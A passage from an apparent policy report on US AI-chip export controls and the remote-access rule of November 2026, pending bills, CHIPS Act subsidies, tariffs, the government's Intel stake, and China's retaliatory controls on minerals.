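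The staff shortage was worst abroad. In 2025, BIS had one export control officer for South-East Asia and Australia. That officer could not inspect every large data centre in Malaysia, let alone check who was using the chips.

CNAS argued that more funding for enforcement would pay for itself, because the penalties in several of the 2024 cases could each have exceeded $200 million. It also suggested rewarding people who report violations, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial fraud. Rewards would suit chip smuggling well because large shipments involve many people, and an insider can quickly tell investigators what they might otherwise need a year to find out.

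### What the November 2026 rule requires

The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026, a week after Huang's resignation. It controls the chips that go into a data centre based on how they will be used there, and does not regulate cloud services directly.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that AI chips are going to a data centre in any foreign country that will provide a "significant volume" of compute to a company based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based there. BIS set the threshold at a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, which is about 758 H200s or 333 B200s, and counts linked data centres together. The rule also covers indirect access, such as renting through a middleman.

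A data centre's owner or operator needs a licence if the centre takes on a large Chinese customer after receiving its chips. Those that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Otherwise they must stop the service or "face future export restrictions", in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security. This threat is serious for a company that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but weaker for one content to keep renting out the chips it has.

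BIS will review the applications case by case, so a Chinese company now has a better chance of renting many chips in Malaysia than of owning them there.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show each user, are exempt because BIS reasoned that they do not pose the same threat. The exemption spares a large legitimate business, but it is difficult to police because the same H200 can rank videos and train language models. ByteDance, for example, runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and also develops language models. The data centre would have to monitor its customer's work to be sure how the chips were being used.

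Any shipment of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report to BIS. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other officials.

A Malaysian company that wants 5,000 H200s needs a licence even if all its customers are Malaysian. Microsoft could install the same chips in Malaysia without a licence, but would need one to rent a large share of them to Alibaba. A Japanese company building a data centre in Osaka would also need a licence only if it had a customer like Alibaba. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had likewise favoured American cloud companies in these markets, though it used numerical caps.

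The rule also gives chip designers in countries that now need licences fewer ways to show a foundry that their products are not restricted AI chips. BIS wants to stop companies from those countries from having powerful chips made elsewhere without its knowledge.

BIS warned that it might punish countries that tolerate evasion, with measures ranging from tougher licensing to limits on their exports to the United States. The rule is already in force, but BIS is accepting comments on it for 60 days.

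The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seemed unwilling to take credit for the rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although BIS normally drafts its own rules. The wording fits with Bessent's criticism of Lutnick. It also leaves unclear who will decide the difficult licence applications, since BIS still has to administer a rule that other officials wrote.

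### What the rule will probably achieve

The effects began within days. Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, according to a Korean report that Nanos and colleagues cite. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers the customers had already ordered. Some data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary.

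These drawbacks also show why the rule should be easier to enforce than a ban on smuggling. A smuggler can close one company and open another, but a data-centre operator has a building, lenders and a continuing need for American hardware. Fear of losing that hardware can change the operator's behaviour before BIS inspects anything. The rule will probably cut large rentals by Chinese companies in South-East Asia sharply, unless BIS grants many licences.

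The rule will also burden companies with no Chinese customers. Garcia Herrero (2026) observed in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. Operators everywhere must now investigate who owns their customers, and those in the five countries must wait for licences that their American competitors do not need. Chinese companies were the main customers in the region's rental market, so the owners of half-finished data centres may struggle to find replacements.

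But a threshold high enough to spare these companies would have missed much useful work. With 757 H200s, just under the limit, a developer could repeat all of DeepSeek-V3's training in about five months. Repeating the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 would take about eight days. A Chinese company could rent that many chips from each of several unconnected data centres. It would have trouble combining them for one large training run, but it could easily divide inference or small experiments among the data centres.

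The largest gap is inside the United States, because the rule applies to exports and a chip that stays in the country is not an export, whoever uses it. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The Carnegie Endowment thought these companies had preferred other countries because American authorities can more easily monitor activity on their own soil. As South-East Asia closes to them, some may accept that risk.

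This would not necessarily be bad for Washington. Patel and colleagues argued before the rule came out that renting was better for the United States than the alternatives, because American companies earn the profits and the government can monitor Chinese developers and cut them off almost at once. Renting also gives those developers less reason to switch to Chinese chips, they argued. An essay that CNAS published made a similar case in its title, *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*.

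The argument about cutting off access is good. Washington cannot recall an H200 from Beijing, but it can have an American-supplied data centre in Johor close an account. The argument about monitoring is weaker. Until 2026 the government collected little information about rentals, and BIS was still trying to map them that August. A customer might also finish training its model and copy the weights to China before officials cut it off. BIS could in principle keep the advantages of renting and reduce these risks by using licences to approve some customers on condition that they report what they are doing. The case-by-case policy allows this, but it would take more staff than BIS has had.

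The rule against renting chips may lead some Chinese companies to buy smuggled ones instead. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to train more models in China and to use foreign data centres more for inference, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Training in China requires chips in China, so companies that lose their rented Blackwells will have more reason to buy smuggled ones. Epoch saw smuggling increase in 2025, and attributed this partly to the April ban on the H20. The rule is therefore likely to work much better if enforcement against smuggling improves at the same time.

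### Three bills in Congress

Members of both parties want to go further and put some of the controls into law, so that a president cannot trade them away. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Scott told Huang that senators were "of one mind" on the subject (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Three of the main bills each address a different weakness.

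**The AI Overwatch Act** would treat sales of advanced AI chips to China rather like arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before licensing them, and Congress would have 30 days to pass a resolution blocking the sale. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, a week after BIS began accepting applications for the H200. Congress would seldom be able to stop a determined president, who could veto the resolution. The bill would mainly make each sale public and open to debate, which the negotiations over the H20 were not.

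**The Chip Security Act** would combat smuggling by requiring exported AI chips to have a way of confirming their location, and sellers to tell BIS if they learned that chips had been diverted. BIS could then find out that 50,000 chips were missing without sending anyone to count them. CNAS had recommended software for this purpose, and the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, notes that the administration's AI plan calls for exploring the idea. The objection is that the bill would confirm Beijing's suspicions about American chips and might put off legitimate buyers, who would worry that a tool for locating chips could also be used to disable them. The bill would also do nothing about renting, because rented chips stay where their owners say they are.

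**The MATCH Act** would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls on chipmaking equipment by a deadline, and would extend US rules to their companies' products if they did not. Its main targets include the older immersion lithography machines that ASML can still sell to many Chinese factories. Patel and colleagues preferred this approach over restricting rentals because it would limit China's ability to replace American chips. The act would revive the dispute with allies that the Biden administration settled in 2024 by exempting them.

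A fourth proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS clear authority over cloud services themselves, including those in the United States. The House has passed it. On 4 December 2026, Nanos and colleagues still listed it and the MATCH Act as legislation "on the way".

None of the three main bills had become law by early December. Unfinished bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The annual defence bill is their supporters' best remaining chance, but an uncertain one, as the GAIN AI Act's failure in 2025 showed.

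## 2020 to 2026: subsidies, tariffs and government stakes for US chipmaking

Export controls limit who can buy AI chips, not where companies make them. Almost all the best chips came from Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own. A blockade, a war or a severe earthquake there could cut off Nvidia's supply, and with it much of the American lead in compute.

By 2022 the United States had about 10% of the world's chip manufacturing capacity, down from more than a third in 1990, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2021 that Taiwan had 92% of the capacity for the most advanced logic chips, those below 10 nanometres, and South Korea had the other 8%, leaving the United States with none.

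Trump's first administration persuaded TSMC to plan a plant in Arizona, and the Biden administration paid companies to build chip plants in the US. Trump's second administration has kept most of those payments and added a larger tax credit, the threat of broad tariffs and a government stake in Intel.

### A small plant in Phoenix

In May 2020, TSMC announced that it would spend $12 billion on a plant in Phoenix. From 2024, the plant would process 20,000 silicon wafers a month using TSMC's 5-nanometre technology, then its most advanced. TSMC could already process about a million wafers a month, so the plant would add about 2% to its capacity, and the technology would be four years old when the plant opened.

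TSMC said it was counting on support from Washington and the state of Arizona. Congress created a grant programme in the annual defence bill in January 2021, but the programme had no funding until Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act on 9 August 2022. By then a worldwide chip shortage had stopped car production lines, which helped the bill win votes from both parties.

### What the CHIPS Act paid for

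The Act provided $39 billion for manufacturing incentives and $11 billion for research. According to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department pays each company's grant in parts as the company completes agreed milestones, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum output. A company that misses a milestone's final deadline loses that payment. If it misses the deadline for the whole project, the department can demand back what it has already paid.

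The Act also created a tax credit for 25% of what a company spends on plants that make chips or chipmaking machines. The credit has no overall limit, and a company that owes too little tax to use all of it can take the rest in cash. On a plant costing $20 billion, the credit could be worth $5 billion. A grant covering 10% of the cost, roughly the share TSMC was given, would add $2 billion.

Companies that took grants had to limit their growth in China for ten years. A Commerce Department rule issued in September 2023 bars them from expanding an advanced chip plant there by more than 5%. For older chips, such as logic at 28 nanometres or above, the limit is 10%, although a company can build more if the output mainly serves the Chinese market. A company that breaks the rule may have to repay its whole grant. The limits mattered most to Samsung and SK Hynix, which already made much of their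 memory in China. They could keep those plants but would have to put their next large expansion elsewhere.

Four companies received most of the money:

| Company | Direct funding | Main sites |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.9 billion | Arizona, Ohio, New Mexico, Oregon |
| TSMC | $6.6 billion, plus up to $5 billion in loans | Arizona |
| Micron | $6.2 billion, later $6.4 billion | New York, Idaho, Virginia |
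| Samsung | $4.7 billion | Texas |

The Congressional Research Service calculated that about 59% of all the award money went to leading-edge logic chips and 20% to leading-edge memory. The department moved slowly, completing all four of these awards between 15 November and 20 December 2024, more than two years after the Act and just after Trump had won the election.

### Trump renegotiates

In March 2025, Trump urged Congress to "get rid of" the Act and argued that tariffs gave companies a better reason to build. Congress kept the Act, so the administration renegotiated the awards. Lutnick told senators in June that grants of "4% or less" of a project's cost seemed more appropriate.

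TSMC and Micron met that standard by promising to invest more, without giving up any money. TSMC's $6.6 billion award was about 10% of its original $65 billion plan, but 4% of the $165 billion plan it announced in March 2025. Micron received another $275 million. By July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no award that the department had publicly cut.

Trump's main tax law, passed in July 2025, raised the tax credit from 25% to 35%. For the $20 billion plant, the increase is worth $2 billion, as much as a 10% grant. Trump had attacked the grants, but he signed a large increase in the tax credit, which was already the bigger subsidy. To qualify for the credit, a company has to begin construction before 31 December 2026.

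### The Intel stake

Intel is the only American company that both designs and makes leading-edge logic chips. By August 2025 it had lost its technical lead to TSMC, was losing money and had few outside customers for its factories. On 7 August, Trump called for its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past investments in Chinese companies. Two weeks later, after the two had met, Intel agreed to give the government 9.9% of its shares.

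The government paid for its Intel shares with $8.9 billion it had already promised the company. About $5.7 billion was the unpaid part of Intel's grant, and $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. The government paid $20.47 a share when the market price was close to $25. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

In return, the Commerce Department dropped its milestones. It agreed to treat all six of Intel's projects as complete once the company had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, which Intel had already done, according to GAO. Intel therefore received the money years early and no longer has to finish any particular plant to keep it.

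One condition gives Intel a reason to stay in manufacturing. If its stake in its factory business falls below 51%, the government can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share. If the market price were $40, the government would pay half what the shares were worth, at the expense of the other shareholders. The arrangement was meant to deter a sale of the factories, according to Intel's finance chief, but it does nothing to make Intel build new ones.

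The department now considers equity when it sets new awards. USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company, gave it shares worth $277 million for a grant of the same size. In effect, the company sold shares to the government. That may still appeal to a company if private investors would pay less for the shares, but it gives the company much less incentive to build than an ordinary grant would.

### A tariff with a large exemption

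Trump threatened chip tariffs throughout 2025, at one point as high as 100%. The 25% duty that took effect in January 2026 was much narrower and fell mainly on H200s bound for China. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that an exemption for American data centres let $143.2 billion of computer processing units enter the country almost free of the duty in the first half of 2026.

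A company deciding where to build had to consider tariffs that might come later. Trump's proclamation raised the possibility of wider tariffs, with relief for companies that invest in American chipmaking (White & Case, *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*). A review that could have ended the data-centre exemption was due on 1 July, but the government had not published it by late August (Stan (2026), *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). In August the administration was preparing duties that might also cover servers, laptops and games consoles, according to the Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops*. Lutnick said on 2 September that companies producing in the United States would pay no tariffs and that others should expect them (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026).

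A broad tariff could be a strong incentive to make chips in the US. Suppose TSMC spends $6,000 to process a wafer in Taiwan and sells it for $15,000, and the same wafer costs 30% more to make in Arizona. Moving production would add $1,800 to the cost, but a 25% duty on the Taiwanese wafer would be $3,750. Arizona would therefore be the cheaper source for American buyers. Taiwan would still be cheaper for a customer in Germany, because the tariff applies only to US imports.

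### The agreement with Taiwan

In January 2026, the United States and Taiwan agreed to a deal that rewarded companies for building in the United States. Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion there, and Taiwan's government would guarantee at least another $250 billion in credit. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that runs the chip subsidies, described the second sum as "additional Taiwan investment". That overstates the commitment, because the government would repay lenders only if borrowers could not.

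The agreement also offered better treatment under the chip tariffs to companies that expanded capacity in the United States, and the government would verify the expansion, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. Under the Commerce Department's published terms, a company building an American plant can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of the chip duties. Once the company finishes the plant, the allowance falls to 1.5 times.

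For a plant that will process 20,000 wafers a month, the company could import the equivalent of 50,000 wafers a month tariff-free during construction and 30,000 afterwards. To keep the larger allowance, it would have to start another plant. The allowances are worth little while most chips are exempt from the tariff, but they protect a company that builds now if the tariff is later extended to more chips.

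TSMC raised its plan by another $100 billion in July 2026, to $265 billion and 12 facilities. NIST attributed the increase to the US agreement with Taiwan. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, thanked the administration but said the investment was "to support the strong multi-year demand from our leading U.S. customers".

### What the plants produce

TSMC's first Arizona plant, or fab, has been making 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024. Its yield, the share of chips that are usable, is comparable to that of TSMC's plants in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reported that Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the fab in 2026. The fab can also make processors for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which use a process of the same generation.

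The other large projects are years from full production, and several companies have moved their dates:

| Project | Product | Earlier target | Current status or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4nm logic | 2024 | In volume production since late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3nm logic | 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2nm logic and below | End of the decade | End of the decade |
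| Intel, Ohio | Logic | 2026 | 2030 |
| Micron, New York | DRAM | 2028 | Third quarter of 2030 |
| Amkor, Arizona | Packaging | 2027 | 2028 |

Samsung also postponed full production in Taylor, Texas, first from 2024 to 2025 and then to 2026. Intel has done better in Arizona than in Ohio. In late 2025 it began production in Arizona on 18A, a process designed to compete with TSMC's 2-nanometre process. But its first 18A products were its own PC processors rather than AI chips for other companies.

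The delays had different causes. TSMC blamed a shortage of workers who could install its equipment, and had to settle a dispute with Arizona unions before it could bring in specialists from Taiwan. Samsung and TSMC were also waiting for their awards. Micron needed approval to fill in more than 200 acres of wetland, and Intel lacked customers. TSMC then moved its second fab forward from 2028 to 2027 because of demand for AI chips. It planned to start installing equipment there in the last quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026).

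GAO found that companies had completed 24 milestones by April 2026, all before their final deadlines, and that nine others were behind schedule. The department had paid out $13.1 billion, or 42% of its direct funding. But $7.9 billion of that had gone to Intel, mostly under its new terms. The other companies had received about $5.2 billion, or 22% of what the department had awarded them.

TSMC's Arizona operations still brought in only about 3% of the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or more than NT$40 billion (Taiwan dollars) out of NT$1.2 trillion, according to a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026, *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元*).

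TSMC's Arizona production also remains at least one generation behind Taiwan's. TSMC began 2-nanometre production in Taiwan in late 2025, before it had made any 3-nanometre chips in Arizona. To keep that lead, Taiwan's parliament passed a law in 2025 that stops TSMC from taking its newest process abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab*. The law allows 2-nanometre production in Arizona once TSMC has introduced its next process, A14, in Taiwan, which it plans to do in 2028. Once TSMC has finished all the fabs it has announced, about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below will be in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix.

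### Packaging and memory still come from Asia

The AI processors TSMC makes in Phoenix, Arizona, must be packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before they can be used, and TSMC still sends some of them to Taiwan for this step. Most HBM comes from South Korea. If a blockade closed Taiwan's ports, the Phoenix plant could keep making processors, but Nvidia would struggle to turn them into products. The first Arizona fab has therefore reduced American dependence on Taiwan less for AI chips than for simpler ones.

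TSMC began early construction work on its first packaging plant in Arizona in 2026. Amkor, an American packaging company, plans to open its own in 2028. SK Hynix has an award for a plant in Indiana that would start packaging HBM the same year, though the memory chips in those HBM stacks could still come from South Korea.

The Commerce Department has weakened its research programme. It cancelled $7.8 billion in awards from the $11 billion that Congress had provided, including $7.4 billion for a national research centre. It also cancelled or paused awards for research on advanced packaging. The department argued that the previous administration had illegally set up the non-profit running the centre, and it now plans to run the centre itself. GAO found that the department had lost at least two years of planning time because of the change and had no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements.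 The cancellations are more likely to hurt American companies trying to develop new methods than TSMC or Amkor, which can still open plants using methods they already have.

### Jobs and costs

*Employment impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025) is the most careful attempt to measure the Act's effect on jobs. It compares counties that already had chip factories with counties that had other high-tech employers but no chipmakers. If job growth in the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any extra growth in the first group is the effect of the Act. The paper estimates that by the end of 2024 the Act had created 15,000 to 16,000 jobs in chipmaking and its equipment and materials, and another 15,000 to 30,000 among other suppliers and in construction.

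Hiring began to rise in mid-2021, after the Senate passed an earlier version of the bill. Erten and colleagues conclude that companies expected the subsidies and acted early. That is plausible, but the chip shortage was at its worst in 2021 and gave chipmakers another reason to hire. Comparing chipmakers with other high-tech employers would not remove the effect of the shortage. Some of the gain may also have been temporary. Industry employment fell from more than 200,000 in 2024 to about 190,000 in early 2025, according to NBER's *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act*.

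Dividing the $39 billion by 16,000 jobs gives about $2.4 million per job, which overstates the cost because the government had paid out little of the money by the end of 2024 and most of the plants had not opened. But chipmaking will never employ many people for the money it costs, so the case for the subsidies has to rest on security. TSMC has about 3,500 employees in Arizona and expects 6,000 in its first three fabs, which will cost $65 billion.

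Reliable figures on the cost of running an American plant are scarce. TechPowerUp's *TSMC Arizona Plant Operations Will Reportedly Cost 30% More Than Taiwan Sites* gives an estimate that TSMC has not confirmed. The Arizona business made a profit of nearly NT$19 billion in the second quarter of 2026, almost half its revenue. This suggests that TSMC can absorb such a gap while demand is so strong, but it does not disprove the 30% estimate, because subsidies reduce the business's costs and customers may pay extra for American chips.

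Chip plants also take longer to build in the United States. TSMC started volume production in Phoenix about three and a half years after construction began, compared with about two years for a typical plant in Taiwan.

### Did the subsidies cause the investment?

The CHIPS Act subsidies probably influenced companies' decisions to build. Several companies waited for the money, including GlobalFoundries, an American maker of older kinds of chips, which held back its construction plans in New York in early 2022 until Congress acted. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant more than two years before the Act, but this is weak evidence that it would have come without subsidies. It was already counting on government support, and it originally planned only one plant of modest size.

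The grants explain much less of what happened after 2024. TSMC added $200 billion to its plans without a larger grant, so its $6.6 billion grant now covers only 2.5% of the total. Demand for AI chips grew enormously over the same period. Intel received the largest grant but delayed its Ohio plant by four years because it lacked customers. A subsidy can make an American plant competitive with a Taiwanese one, but few companies will finish a plant if they do not expect to sell its output.

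The tax credit probably matters more than the grants. If half of TSMC's $265 billion qualified at 35%, the credit would be worth about $46 billion, seven times the company's grant. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026 but has announced no production date for it. The deadline for starting construction to qualify for the credit was less than four weeks away, which may explain the timing.

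Most likely, early subsidies, or the expectation of them, brought TSMC to Arizona, and customer demand and the tax credit then made expansion attractive. No study has measured how much investment each one caused. Announced totals are a poor guide to how much companies will build. At the groundbreaking, Trump put TSMC's investment at $365 billion, and the company then explained that it was still $265 billion.

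### Would tariffs have been cheaper?

When TSMC added the first $100 billion in March 2025, CBS News reported that Lutnick contrasted the Biden administration's grant with the new pledge and credited Trump's tariffs. There was no special tariff on chips at the time, so at most the threat of one had worked. A threat costs the Treasury nothing, but TSMC could also expect the tax credit on much of what it built. At 35%, the credit on $100 billion would cost the Treasury up to $35 billion.

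Unlike subsidies, a broad tariff would raise revenue. A 25% duty on the $143.2 billion of processing units imported in the first half of 2026 would have raised almost $36 billion, nearly as much in six months as Congress provided for manufacturing incentives over five years. American cloud and AI companies would have paid most of it. Their suppliers could not have avoided the duty quickly, since a new fab takes years to build, and American compute would have been more expensive in the meantime. That would have conflicted with the export controls, which are meant to keep the United States ahead in compute.

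Tariffs also leave chipmakers with more political risk than tax credits do. A company can count on a tax credit once it has started building, while a president can lift a tariff at any time. TSMC must expect an Arizona fab to run for decades, so a tariff that might disappear after the next election is a weak reason to build one. The claim that tariffs would have encouraged US chipmaking more cheaply is true only of the government's own budget, and the administration has not yet tested it there, because it exempted the most important imports and kept the subsidies.

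### The government as Intel's owner and regulator

The stake has some advantages over a grant. If Intel recovers, taxpayers share the profit, and by the end of 2025 its shares were trading well above the price the government had paid. Customers may also be more willing to rely on Intel's factories if they think Washington will not let the company fail. Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to invest $5 billion in Intel and develop products with it, but did not commit to having Intel make its AI chips.

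The Commerce Department received the shares, which gives it a conflict of interest. Its bureau BIS decides whether Intel may sell restricted chips to China. The department also investigates imports that compete with Intel's products and negotiates subsidies with Intel's rivals. TSMC and Samsung could reasonably wonder whether they will get equal treatment.

The potential profit is unlikely to corrupt these decisions. If an export licence added $1 billion to Intel's value, the government's shares would gain about $100 million, which is trivial in a federal budget of roughly $7 trillion. But the officials who bought the stake have a political reason to keep the investment from failing. They might approve an Intel sale to China, or press a company to place orders with Intel, when they would not do the same for AMD. BIS keeps individual licence decisions confidential, so outsiders would find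 it hard to tell whether it had favoured Intel.

Intel warned investors that having the US government as a major shareholder could harm its business abroad, for example by exposing it to foreign laws on subsidies. It earned 76% of its revenue outside the United States in 2024. Chinese officials who already distrusted Nvidia's chips had a more obvious reason to distrust Intel's, because the US government owned part of the company.

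Moving the shares to another agency and setting a date to sell them would reduce the conflict inside the Commerce Department, but it would not protect Intel from political pressure. Trump had already demanded its chief executive's resignation when the government owned no shares.

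## 2019 to 2026: lost sales and Chinese retaliation

Export controls need little public money, but they cost American companies sales, and since 2023 China has responded with controls on minerals that American factories need. Critics argue that lost sales will eventually weaken the industry the controls are meant to protect, because chip companies fund research from their revenue. There is good evidence that suppliers lost money, but much weaker evidence that this reduced research, at least for AI chips. China's mineral controls have had a clearer effect, leading Washington to suspend some of its own restrictions.

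### What American suppliers lost

In *Securing Technological Leadership* (Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2024), Crosignani, Han and colleagues measured what happened to American suppliers when BIS restricted their Chinese customers. They collected the dates on which BIS added Chinese organisations to the Entity List and two related lists, then matched the names to a database of companies' suppliers. Their share-price analysis covered 250 cases between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 suppliers.

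Their method, an event study, compares a company's share price with the price it would probably have had without the news. The researchers used prices from 50 to 150 days before a listing to estimate how each supplier's shares usually moved with the market. For example, if the market's movements implied a rise of 1% and the shares fell by 1.5%, they attributed the difference of 2.5 percentage points to the listing. The average loss was also 2.5%, or $857 million per supplier. Multiplying by 156 gives roughly $130 billion.

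The researchers also compared the suppliers' accounts with those of similarly sized exporters to China in the same industry that had no restricted customers. Over the following three years, the affected suppliers' revenue was 8.6% lower than it would otherwise have been, and they employed 6.6% fewer people. They did not find new customers in the United States or allied countries to replace the Chinese ones. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, perhaps because they feared that those customers would pass goods on or face restrictions next.

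The listed Chinese companies adapted better. They replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Their existing suppliers outside the United States also gained revenue, especially those in allied countries.

The $130 billion is a fall in market value, which reflects investors' expectations of future earnings, so it is not an annual cost. The estimate also depends heavily on the largest companies. An average loss of $857 million, at 2.5% of market value, implies an average supplier worth about $34 billion, and if the largest suppliers' shares fell by less than 2.5%, the total is too high. The study mostly covers restrictions on named companies before the October 2022 rule, so it cannot show what the controls on AI chips cost. It also does not estimate the value of the security benefits.

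### Did Nvidia cut its research?

*US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*, published by CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that the controls deprive American companies of the revenue they need to keep their lead. It cited the New York Fed study by Crosignani and colleagues, but they found no significant fall in the suppliers' capital spending, and their main tests did not cover research.

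Nvidia is the most important test case for AI chips. The table shows its revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, from edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, and its research spending, calculated from the percentages in *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements*.

| Year to late January | Total revenue | Revenue from Chinese customers | China's share | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
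| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% | $8.7 billion |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% | $12.9 billion |
| 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% | $18.5 billion |

China's share of Nvidia's revenue halved in the year of the H20 ban, while the company's research spending rose by more than 40%. The ban did hurt at first. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unusable H20 stock and orders, which was more than its entire research budget of $4.0 billion for that quarter. A year later, the quarterly research budget had reached $6.3 billion, according to NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Nvidia spent $19.3 billion on share buybacks in the same three months, so it could have paid for far more research.

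Nvidia might still have spent more on research if it had made the Chinese sales. It lost about $2.5 billion of H20 revenue in the quarter to April 2025 and expected to lose another $8 billion in the next. If it had spent 8.6% of that revenue on research, the same share as of its other revenue, its research budget for the year would have been about $900 million, or 5%, higher.

Nvidia could absorb the loss because customers elsewhere wanted more chips than its suppliers could make. Its commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). When manufacturing capacity is scarce, a company that cannot sell to China can often use the capacity to make chips for other customers. It cannot redirect finished chips designed for China, which is why the sudden H20 ban was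 so expensive.

The critics' argument is more plausible for companies without this excess demand. Makers of chipmaking equipment sell a much larger share of their output to China, and a foreign competitor may take the business they lose. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from another Washington think tank, warns of harm to innovation across the chip industry, but it models a hypothetical policy that would cut American chip companies off from China almost completely. Its results are a reason to avoid such a policy, but they are weaker evidence against the existing controls.

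### From gallium to rare earths

China announced its first big mineral controls in July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its export limits on lithography machines. From August, exporters would need a licence to sell gallium or germanium abroad. Gallium is used in radar, phone and power chips, and germanium in fibre-optic cables and night-vision lenses. China produced about 98% of the world's newly refined gallium and about 60% of its germanium. Exports of both fell almost to zero in August while sellers waited for licences, then partly recovered.

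Later measures followed American actions just as closely:

| American action | Chinese response |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2024: controls on high-bandwidth memory and 140 new listings | 3 December: ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| 2 April 2025: broad tariffs | 4 April: licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them |
| 30 September 2025: rule on affiliates of listed companies | 9 October: licences for five more rare earths and for some foreign goods containing Chinese ones |

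The December 2024 ban was the first to single out the United States. It also forbade companies in other countries to pass the Chinese materials on to American buyers, much as BIS controls re-exports of American goods. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete ban on gallium and germanium would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, about 0.01% of the economy. Reuters reported in July 2025 that American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico had risen sharply, which suggested that middlemen were moving Chinese metal through those countries to evade the ban.

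Rare earths gave Beijing much more power. Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets work at high temperatures in products such as car motors and missiles, and China made about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets. The magnets are cheap, but a car factory cannot finish a vehicle without them. In May 2025, Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week because it was short of magnets.

Beijing's April licensing of mineral exports was a response to tariffs, so chip controls do not fully explain it. But Washington retaliated with chip controls. In late May, it required licences to sell chip-design software to China, which affected Cadence and Synopsys. It dropped the requirement in early July, after Beijing agreed to speed up its mineral licences. The H20 decision followed within two weeks, and Lutnick linked that to magnets too.

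### The affiliates rule

On 30 September 2025, BIS published a rule to stop companies on the Entity List from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. The list's restrictions would automatically cover any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed entities (Federal Register, 2025).

The rule adds up the listed owners' shares. If one listed company owns 30% of a Shanghai toolmaker and another owns 25%, the total is 55% and the toolmaker is covered. If the toolmaker owns half of a company in Singapore, that company is covered too. BIS no longer had to find and name each subsidiary, but exporters had to investigate who owned their customers.

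BIS estimated that suspending the rule would mean only 245 fewer licence applications in a year. That figure probably understates the rule's importance, because many exporters would drop a doubtful customer rather than apply for a licence. Crosignani and colleagues had found that suppliers dropped Chinese customers that were not on the list. Applied Materials told investors that the rule would cost it about $600 million in revenue over its next financial year.

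China responded on 9 October with rules modelled largely on American law. From 1 December, companies anywhere in the world would need a Chinese licence to export certain magnets and other goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. China would also restrict foreign goods made with its rare-earth technology, much as the US foreign direct product rule restricts foreign goods made with American technology, and would apply its own 50% ownership test. It said it would review applications case by case when the materials were for making chips at 14 nanometres or below, which would have given Chinese officials some say over the supply chain for Nvidia's processors.

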